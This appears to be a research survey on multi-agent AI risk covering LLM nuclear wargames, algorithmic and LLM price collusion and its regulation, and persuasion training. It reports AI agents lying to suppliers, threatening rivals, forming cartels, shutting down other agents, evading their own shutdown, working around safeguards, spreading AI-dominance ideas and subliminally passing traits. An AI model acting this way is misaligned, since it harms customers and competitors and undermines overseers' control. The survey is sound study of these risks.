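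Models were much more cautious in a test without an opponent or a score. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to advise countries in scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. On questions about how far to escalate, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

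Some of the contrast with Payne's 95% comes from the way the two studies count. His games averaged about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, then

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

of games would include at least one. That still leaves a large gap, which may come from the scoring, the deadlines or an opponent that hits back.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice varied between runs. They asked each model every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A single dramatic game is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

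In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the objective given to AI players matters most in whether they escalate. Their players led two nuclear powers in a border dispute and could make any move they liked. The players avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players started using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in more than the objective, so they don't claim to have settled the question. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one crisis, changing only the objective and whether players choose their moves from a menu.

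Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point instead to the models' training data. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Both explanations could be right, since an order to win may lead a model to draw on training data about winning.

These simulations can show how a model responds to a deadline, an objective or an untrustworthy opponent. Panda and Reddie stress that the simulations reveal little about how human leaders would act. They are also weak evidence of what the models would do with real weapons. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study would make that decision as a move in an academic game. A model may also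 repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

### Would agents fight in real use?

Anthropic's coding experiment is better evidence about deployment than the nuclear games, because the agents had an ordinary job and nobody assigned them to be enemies. Mythos 5 agents have also fought when a faulty software set-up made them share resources. Many shut down other agents, and disguised their programs or launched decoys to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping their work.

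But the coding experiment guaranteed a conflict by giving three agents incompatible orders and enough control of one machine to lock each other out. It can therefore show what agents do in a conflict, but not how often conflicts occur. A company could prevent many such conflicts by letting only one agent change a live program or having a person approve changes.

Anthropic's internal monitoring of a later model, Mythos 5.1, gives a rough guide to how often agents overstep in ordinary work. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safeguards or started helper agents with permission checks turned off. It did so to finish the user's task, which was also the agents' aim in the coding experiment. These cases were not conflicts between agents. A low rate can still add up, since 0.01% of a million daily outputs would be 100 incidents a day.

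The rate may also change with each new model, because it depends on training. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and to resist hostile agents. Claude then began to lie, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Developers can't simply drop such training, because an agent that trusts everyone is easy to exploit. But Anderson warns that an agent that learns to keep pursuing its goal when other agents interfere may also become harder for people to correct.

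## Do learning systems collude without being told to?

Agents that stop competing with each other can also harm third parties. In tacit collusion, for example, sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In simulations, both simple pricing programs and language models have reached high prices without being told to. Researchers disagree about what keeps those prices high, and there is less evidence from real markets than from simulations.

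### How the threat of a price war works

Suppose two firms each earn $15 a day while both hold a high price, and $10 a day when they compete. A firm that undercuts the high price earns $25 that day. Both follow the same policy as the coffee shops, which economists call a grim trigger: after one cut, they compete for ever. If *γ* is again the weight on tomorrow's profit (the discount factor), holding the price is worth 15 / (1 − *γ*) in total, and cutting it is worth 25 + 10*γ* / (1 − *γ*). Holding is at least as good when

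*γ* ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

which here is (25 − 15) / (25 − 10), or two thirds. The top of the fraction is the one-day gain from cutting. The bottom is that gain plus what the price war costs on each later day. For the coffee shops North and South, with profits of $360, $300 and $200, the same formula gives the 0.375 found earlier.

Most firms value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so how quickly a rival notices a price cut often matters more. If the rival takes *k* periods to respond, the condition becomes *γ*^*k* ≥ 2/3. With *γ* = 0.95, the high price can survive a delay of seven periods but not eight. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes keeps *k* small, so automated pricing can make collusion easier even if the software learns nothing.

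More sellers make collusion harder. If *n* firms sell identical goods and share a monopoly's profit equally, a firm that undercuts the others takes nearly all of that profit for a day, and competition then reduces every firm's profit to zero. Undercutting is therefore not worthwhile if the discount factor *γ* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.875 for eight.

The formula shows when a high price can last, but not how programs that begin by choosing at random would reach one, since competing every day is also an equilibrium.

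### Two programs and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the experiment that started most of the current debate in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two programs sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. Most customers prefer the cheaper product, but some buy the other one anyway. Competition would bring the price to about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. Each program chooses from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

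Every period, each program goes through the same steps:

1. **Observe.** It reads the two prices from the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs.
2. **Choose.** It picks either a random price or the price with the highest estimated value for that pair. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice falls from 100% at the start to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.
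3. **Update.** It revises its estimate for the price it has just charged.

The update rule is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

where *s* is the previous pair of prices, *a* is the price chosen, *π* is the profit it earned and *s*′ is the new pair. The last term is the highest value that the program expects from the new pair onwards. The simpler rule in the earlier coffee-shop example left this term out, so it could register only today's profit. With the extra term, a program can learn that a profitable cut today leads to a pair of prices from which profits are poor.

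The researchers ended a session once neither program's preferred price had changed, for any of the 225 pairs, in 100,000 periods. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the share of the possible extra profit that the programs captured:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average was 85% in the main experiment, and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of exploration. It fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four. When the researchers lowered *γ* to 0.35, the programs captured only 16%. Programs that had no access to earlier prices also gained little. Both results fit the theory that high prices depend on expected future losses.

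To test for punishment, the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its own price, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. When the starting price was 1.78, for example, the other program dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. The forced cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, although no one had programmed them to do so or given them a way to communicate.

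### Is it really punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices were again high, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A forced price cut was again unprofitable, in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other program cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, as if its rival had undercut it.

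This test is weak by itself, because a punishment scheme may respond to any departure from the usual price. A stronger test is whether any deviation is profitable. In the forced cut, the program returns to its old policy after one period, but a firm that wanted to exploit its rival would plan further ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each program's fixed policy and found that it would raise profit by 17.5% on average. The gain was still 10.4% in five pairs that they trained until behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done. A threat that leaves such gains available wouldn't deter a rival that searched for them, but these programs had stopped trying prices at random by the end of training and so were no longer searching.

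The programs also cooperated only with the partner they had trained with. When the researchers paired programs from different sessions and switched learning off, the average price fell to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In another test, they paired each program with a partner that followed a grim trigger strategy, starting at a high price and switching permanently to a low one if undercut. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut it and set off a permanent price war.

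Customers pay just as much whether the threat of punishment or a lack of experimentation keeps prices high. But a cartel that rests on a lack of experimentation should be easier to break, since a competitor that plans ahead could profit by undercutting it. It is also harder to prove. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that tests designed to find punishment can miss high prices that don't depend on it.

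### High prices without a threat

In the coffee shop example, poor learning alone can keep prices up. Suppose North tries $9 on a day when South charges $8. North gets ten customers and earns $50, so its program records $9 as a bad price. Later both shops settle at $10 and earn $300 each. North would now earn $450 at $9, but its program has stopped experimenting and still estimates that $9 earns $50. If South's program has made the same mistake, both shops keep charging $10 even though neither is threatening the other.

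Q-learning, the method that Calvano and colleagues used, updates its estimate only for the price just charged. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), the economist John Asker and his co-authors traced high prices to this limitation. When they had short-sighted programs also update their estimates for the prices they hadn't charged, prices fell to the competitive level.

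Other settings also affect collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, describes studies in which programs that explored enough did not collude, and others in which learned collusion broke down outside the training environment. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the programs 200 prices to choose from instead of 15, with the same amount of training, the average price fell from 64% of the way to the monopoly level to 23%. The survey also reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

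Learning to collude can also be very slow. At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour. Slowness is now a weaker objection, because *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in some runs.

High prices can also arise without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) considers a market in which one seller uses a competent learning algorithm and the other picks prices at random with fixed probabilities. The second seller can't threaten its rival because it doesn't respond to what the rival does, but it can choose probabilities that lead the learner to charge a high price. Prices can end up well above the competitive level even when both sellers are doing as well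 as possible against each other.

*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) objects to calling this collusion because only one of the two sellers is behaving uncompetitively. The dispute is partly about terminology, but it matters for regulation. If a regulator bans only algorithms that retaliate, an unresponsive seller can comply and still raise prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) therefore treats collusion as one kind of anti-competitive pricing.

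### Language models as price-setters

Language models learn a good deal about markets in training, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of periods of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two copies of GPT-4 in the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each copy received its own costs, sales and profits, along with both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and wrote notes for its next turn. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or avoiding price wars, and they couldn't exchange messages.

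The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they told the model that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, and profits came close to a monopoly's. Each run lasted only 300 periods.

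The models' notes gave a clue about why. The models rarely mentioned price wars, but when they did, it was nearly always as something to avoid. These notes had a small effect on prices. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup (the gap between the monopoly price and cost). Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

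The evidence that the models punished one another is weaker. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, when a rival cut its price by one dollar, a seller cut its own by about ten cents in the next period. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward and punishment. But an ordinary competitor in this market would also lower its price somewhat after a rival's cut, so the response doesn't distinguish punishment from normal competition.

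One result fits the theory of tacit collusion badly. Telling the models to prefer earlier profit to later profit lowers *γ*, which should have made collusion harder to sustain. But average prices hardly changed, and the models wrote about price wars more often than before. They may be following a general idea that price wars are bad for business without working out whether cutting prices would be profitable.

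In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The sellers charged an average of 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly, and earned about 43% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition.

Other experiments let the sellers talk. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three sellers traded for ten rounds, and each could send the others a public message every round. Every customer bought from the cheapest seller. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices drifted upwards or if the winning price stayed at 15 or more when the goods cost 10. This happened in one of five runs with plain instructions, none of five when the sellers were told to value long-term returns, and three of five when they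 were also given a patient personality. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance.

Anthropic found faster collusion in a pricing game with three to eight Claude agents, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they formed a cartel on their own and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent had argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

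Matching prices don't prove collusion, since sellers of identical goods also match prices when they compete hard. How far the price is above cost matters more. The agreements on minimum prices are clearer evidence, and they suggest that language models will readily collude if they can communicate, as models also did in Vending-Bench Arena, where they formed cartels. A firm that tests its pricing agent alone would miss this behavior. Asking the agent wouldn't help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't.

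### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied how the stations' margins changed (the difference between what they charged for fuel and what they paid for it).

Stations didn't announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. A station might also adopt software because its local market is changing, which would make the software look responsible for the change. To reduce this problem, they used adoption across a station's brand to predict the station's own adoption, since head office often makes such decisions.

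*Learning to Charge More* also reports that margins rose only in markets with more than one station. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained as well. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition.

The study can't show how it did so. The researchers inferred which stations used software and couldn't inspect the programs. These may have learned to hold prices up, followed rules that people wrote, or reacted so quickly that undercutting was no longer profitable. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that the stations changed prices about once an hour. Programs that learned as slowly as the Q-learning programs in the 2020 simulations couldn't have learned to collude in the time available,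 so if the stations' software did learn to, it must have used a faster method or had a head start.

Broader data suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. A firm might charge more because its software found customers willing to pay more, even if competition has not weakened.

### Why does competition law fit badly?

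Competition law mostly targets agreements. *Learning to Charge More* explains that tacit coordination without communication is generally lawful, including when programs that never communicate set high prices. In *United States v. Topkins*, poster sellers on Amazon had agreed on prices and then written software to carry out the agreement. The software made the cartel easier to run, but prosecutors could still rely on the sellers' agreement.

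If two programs learn high prices independently, there may be no agreement to find. The owners may not know what their programs have learned. Punishing the owners for high prices alone would also be hard to justify, since a firm may charge more because its costs are higher or its product is better.

Recent American law has dealt mainly with firms that share software or data. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) describes a Senate bill from January 2024 that would have banned pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data to facilitate collusion, and given enforcers a tool for auditing algorithms. Congress did not pass it, but states passed their own laws.

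California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, bans the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The term covers any method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also forbids coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. It makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners to recommend prices.

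In 2025, RealPage, whose software recommends rents, agreed to a settlement with the US Justice Department that restricts its use of landlords' private data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* the same year, however, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed Cendyn's pricing software, because the licences themselves did not restrain competition between the hotels.

These laws and cases leave a gap for programs that learn from public prices. Two shops that use the same language model to respond to each other's prices might fall within California's definition of a common algorithm, but a plaintiff would still need to show a conspiracy or coercion. Prosecutors still expect firms to understand their software. In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He was describing what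 makes a compliance programme serious, and his remark doesn't make tacit collusion an offence.

### What could regulators do instead?

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that uses a firm's pricing data and needs no evidence of an agreement. For each price the firm charged, the regulator checks whether the firm would have earned more by charging a different price on those days, with its rivals' prices unchanged. If North and South both charge $10 every day, each earns $300 but would have earned $450 at $9, so both fail the test by $150 a day. If every seller passes over a long period, prices should be competitive.

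The test would catch both collusion that depends on punishment and high prices that come from poor learning. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), it would also catch the unresponsive seller who manipulates a learner. However, a regulator would have to estimate how many customers each untried price would have attracted, and firms could dispute those estimates. Some firms would also fail the test because their software performed poorly. Hartline and colleagues see no loss in banning such software if it produces uncompetitive prices.

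Another approach is to change how the programs learn. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* suggests adding a penalty to the reward that a Q-learning program receives, but finds that the right penalty depends on the market. Regulators could also disrupt pairs of programs that have learned together, for example by requiring firms to retrain them. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners and let them keep learning, the share of extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, but it partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Regulators would therefore have to repeat the disruption, and do so more often for programs that learn faster.

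For language models, the simplest remedy is to tell them not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a system of automatic fines. Two firms run by language models chose how much of each of two products to make, and the market set the prices. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each making mostly one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers used three models, paired both with copies of themselves and with each other, and ran each version of the rules 90 times.

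In one version, the models had no rules against collusion. In another, their instructions banned it. In the last, a program monitored the firms' output for signs of market division. It issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could eventually suspend a firm from the market. Firms could earn relief from fines by competing again.

| Degree of collusion | No rules | Written ban | Automatic fines |
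|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Strong | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| Moderate | 18% | 20% | 28% |
| Mild | 11% | 11% | 48% |

The ban made little difference overall, and the average level of collusion actually rose when two copies of GPT-5 Mini received it. The fines worked much better. They should deter collusion when

*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from colluding

where *p* is the chance of detection and *S* is the size of the penalty. If collusion earns a firm $15 a round instead of $10, and the regulator detects it half the time, the penalty must be worth at least $10 a round. A written ban with no enforcement sets *S* to zero, so it works only if the model cares about the rule itself.

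The experiment made detection unusually easy. The program saw every firm's exact output, and the researchers had tuned the fines in trial runs of the same market. The signs that triggered fines were also close to the researchers' measures of collusion, so a model could have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that, so it is hard to tell how much customers would have saved. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may find ways around fixed thresholds, and want to test the system with more than two firms and with firms that can talk to each other.

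## Where do goals that nobody set come from?

Agents that fix prices usually pursue the profit their owners asked for, and only their method is unwelcome. But training can change what an agent pursues. A system that learns from customers' choices may come to prioritize persuading them above telling the truth. Agents that work together can also adopt one another's goals and abandon their own tasks.

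### Learning what wins customers

Suppose North's program now writes the coffee shop's advertisements. Each morning it writes two, customers pick the one they like better, and the program trains on the winner. At first, 2% of its ads falsely call the beans organic. If *p* is the share of ads with the false claim, and such an ad beats an honest one with probability *w*, the share among the winners is

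*p* [1 + (2*w* − 1)(1 − *p*)]

With *w* = 0.6, the share rises to 2.4% after one round and about 11% after ten, if the program reproduces whatever it trains on. Nobody asked for false claims, and the program doesn't need a plan to deceive. If customers could check the beans and *w* fell to 0.4, the same training would make the claim rarer.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this kind of training on two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people with different life stories. Each read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one. The models then trained on the message most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In a second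 version, called text feedback, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The best-known results pair each gain with a harm. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The increases in harm are relative, often from a low base. The sales and election pairs also combine results from different trained models, so they don't show the gain and harm for any single model. The table follows each model through text-feedback training.

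| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Qwen's false social media posts nearly tripled, and the figures barely changed across GPT-4o's three scoring runs. Llama's 14% rise in deceptive marketing is much less reliable. It amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, and in two of the three scoring runs the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate. On social media, Llama won more contests and became more accurate.

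The simulated audience judged only the messages, so the model wasn't penalized for inventing details. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and education instead of life stories, misleading pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but disinformation in the election task didn't change on average.

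El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions by Llama. The readers chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so its persuasiveness carried over to real people. But the test didn't measure whether buyers would notice false claims and stop trusting the seller, which would lower *w*. If AI assistants come to shop for people, the simulated audience will look more like the real one, and sellers could cheaply train their models against it.

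### Training for rivalry

Andon Labs made competitors part of the task in Vending-Bench Arena, the vending-machine test in which Claude lied and threatened rivals. The agents email suppliers and each other, set prices and try to end the year with the most money.

According to Claude World, a fan site, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to win by recruiting all three of its competitors into a price cartel. The site also reports that it got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought only from them. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly.

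Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 attributes some of this to Opus 4.7's training in business and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or attempts to gain power over rivals, but the model still fixed prices, though less often, so Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared is too strong. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, the reason usually seemed to be the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics.

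Earnings fell sharply after the change. In the single-player version of the test, which starts each model with $500, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at the highest reasoning setting and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. The newer model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. Anthropic attributes the drop to weaker bargaining and less resistance to scams. But Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy note about a hundred times per run, so its better conduct may partly reflect a weaker grasp of the business. The two models also differ in other ways, so to isolate the effect of the training, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without it.

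The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5, released in June, planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and lied to a supplier about a rival quote. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, while Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear in about one in ten such comparisons. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 later broke 11 truces with competitors and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

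GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude and finished ahead of both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so misconduct wasn't necessary to win. The models often identified their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real, so its record in the Arena may overstate how badly it would treat real customers. However, in one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it anyway as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

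### Why would so many goals lead to money and influence?

Fable 5's plan for its competitor was a means to profit. Money, computing power, influence and allies help with most tasks, and an agent that is switched off can't finish any task. An agent may therefore pursue these resources and try to stay switched on without anyone having asked it to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same instruments.

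The argument applies more strongly to ambitious goals. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p*₀ using what it has and *p*₁ if it first gets more resources. If success is worth *V* and getting the resources costs *c*, they are worth having when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V* > *c*

Suppose achieving a goal is worth *V* = 100 points and acquiring extra resources loses an agent *c* = 2 points. An agent that has to order tomorrow's coffee beans already succeeds 99% of the time, so extra resources can add at most 1 point, and it does better to just place the order. An agent that has to build the country's largest coffee chain might use extra resources to raise its chances from 1% to 10%, which is worth 9 points. A likely penalty for breaking rules raises *c*, and so does training that makes an agent averse to breaking them.

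Agents with modest goals can still compete intensely when a resource is scarce. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. Each was only trying to finish its own jobs, but with no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot thirty times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Similarly, in some of the shutdown experiments, the models that sabotaged the shutdown mechanism were trying to finish a simple task.

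The formula shows when more resources would help an agent, but not whether the agent will seek them. It must also think of the option, look far enough ahead to see its value, and have no stronger reason to avoid it. Opus 4.8 had the same goal of making money as Opus 4.7, and influence over its rivals would have been just as useful to it, but Andon Labs didn't find it seeking any. Evidently, a goal that makes influence useful isn't enough to make a model seek it. Training also affects whether it does, perhaps by rewarding the tactic directly or by weakening the model's objections to it.

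### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

If ambitious agents have more use for allies, the groups that agents form without permission may be more ambitious than the average agent. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls these groups rogue swarms and argues that three processes push them toward greater ambition: formation, drift and selection. He expects all three to get stronger as AI becomes more capable.

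**Formation** depends on which agents look for help. Suppose one agent in a hundred has an ambitious goal that it shouldn't have, and half of these agents try to recruit others. If only 1% of ordinary agents do the same, the ambitious ones make up about a third of all recruiters. But if ordinary agents get stuck often and 10% of them look for help, the ambitious share falls to about 5%. Current agents do get stuck on ordinary work. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents seem to have sought each other out mainly after failing to make progress on their assigned tasks. Anderson expects that as agents improve, those that still get stuck will mostly be the ones attempting something very hard. That seems right but incomplete, because people also give more capable agents harder work, so ordinary agents may keep getting stuck. Formation can also only amplify ambitious goals that some agent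 already has.

**Drift** concerns what happens once a group exists. Anderson argues that if members sometimes pick up new goals, the more ambitious ones will spread further because they give an agent more reason to influence others. He calls this part of the argument more speculative and acknowledges that the July group stuck to its narrow interest in the evaluation.

The closest experimental test gives drift little support. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one instructions to spread a cause, such as whale welfare or the dominance of AI over people. Another language model had refined these instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as converted only if its own memory file clearly argued for the cause.

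Harmless causes generally spread among agents running on every model tested. The cause of AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Its spread could have alarming results, with Gemini agents dropping their coding work, writing scripts to keep the message in place and discussing "purging" other agents that hadn't joined. More dangerous steps were rare, and agents probed the computer network in only one of twenty trials. Agents whose instructions included a short warning about such ideas were almost immune to them.

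In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and then forgot the conversation, so an idea could survive only in their files. If an agent that has adopted an idea persuades each agent it meets with probability *p*, the idea spreads through a large population when each such agent meets more than 1/*p* others, or more than five if *p* is 20%. Some ideas kept spreading through ten of these paired meetings but became milder. A message about American dominance turned into a remark that the agents depended on a common type of processor and the Linux operating system. A manifesto for AI supremacy became advice to keep a framework running until people decided what it was for.

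Anderson's argument predicts the opposite. Each agent restated the idea in its own words and blended it with its original instructions to be helpful, which usually made the idea more acceptable to the next agent. The ideas that stayed intact mostly did so because they included instructions to copy them word for word. Ideas can therefore spread well without being ambitious, and ambitious ones may spread only once they have lost that quality.

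The experiment may still understate the danger. Its agents had to abandon their work for an unrelated cause, whereas the agents in July passed around tricks for a task they already had. Anderson suspects that the July agents were easier to influence because their peers' behaviour helped justify what they were already inclined to do. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) gives this some support, as it found that language-model agents take up a claim more readily when it fits what they already believe. It also found that removing an established belief from a group is harder than keeping it out in the first place. The study was about beliefs, not goals, but if goals behave the same way, a warning will do much more good before an idea takes hold than after.

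**Selection** occurs when monitoring removes most rogue groups but misses some. The survivors will tend to be persistent and well hidden, and Anderson infers that they will also be more ambitious. That inference is the weakest step, because a group can be persistent in pursuing a small goal, and an ambitious group has to do more, which gives people more chances to notice it. Suppose each suspicious action has a 1% chance of exposing a group. A modest group that takes two such actions a day has an 82% chance of staying hidden for ten days, while an ambitious group that takes twenty a day has a 13% chance. Selection would then favour quiet groups with small aims, unless the ambitious ones were also much better at hiding.

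Selection could also affect later models through their training data, which will probably include accounts of incidents like the one in July. Anderson doesn't expect a large effect from this, but worries that repeated incidents could teach new models to form such groups. Filtering out the accounts might not be enough, because a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. The first demonstrations involved simple preferences, such as a liking for owls. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex traits can also pass between models this way. In one experiment, the researchers steered a model to cheat at chess, then trained others on number sequences it had written.

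This route may be less robust than it sounds. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer depends heavily on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it was sensitive to details such as whether the model saw the same opening instructions in training and in testing. The *Beyond Owls* experiments also used LoRA, so they don't show whether the transfer happens without it.

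Formation is the most plausible of the three processes because it requires only agents that look for help when they can't succeed alone. Drift and selection could each make a group less ambitious as easily as more ambitious.

### Goals that come and go

The goals in most of these experiments depend on context, meaning the instructions, messages and files that an agent has in front of it. They are more fragile than the lasting goals imagined in much of the older writing about dangerous AI, where a system pursues its goal in every situation and hides it when people are watching. Fable 5 schemed against competitors in a business game, but even there it refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The agents that adopted AI dominance as a goal did so after a colleague's messages, and a few words of warning prevented it.

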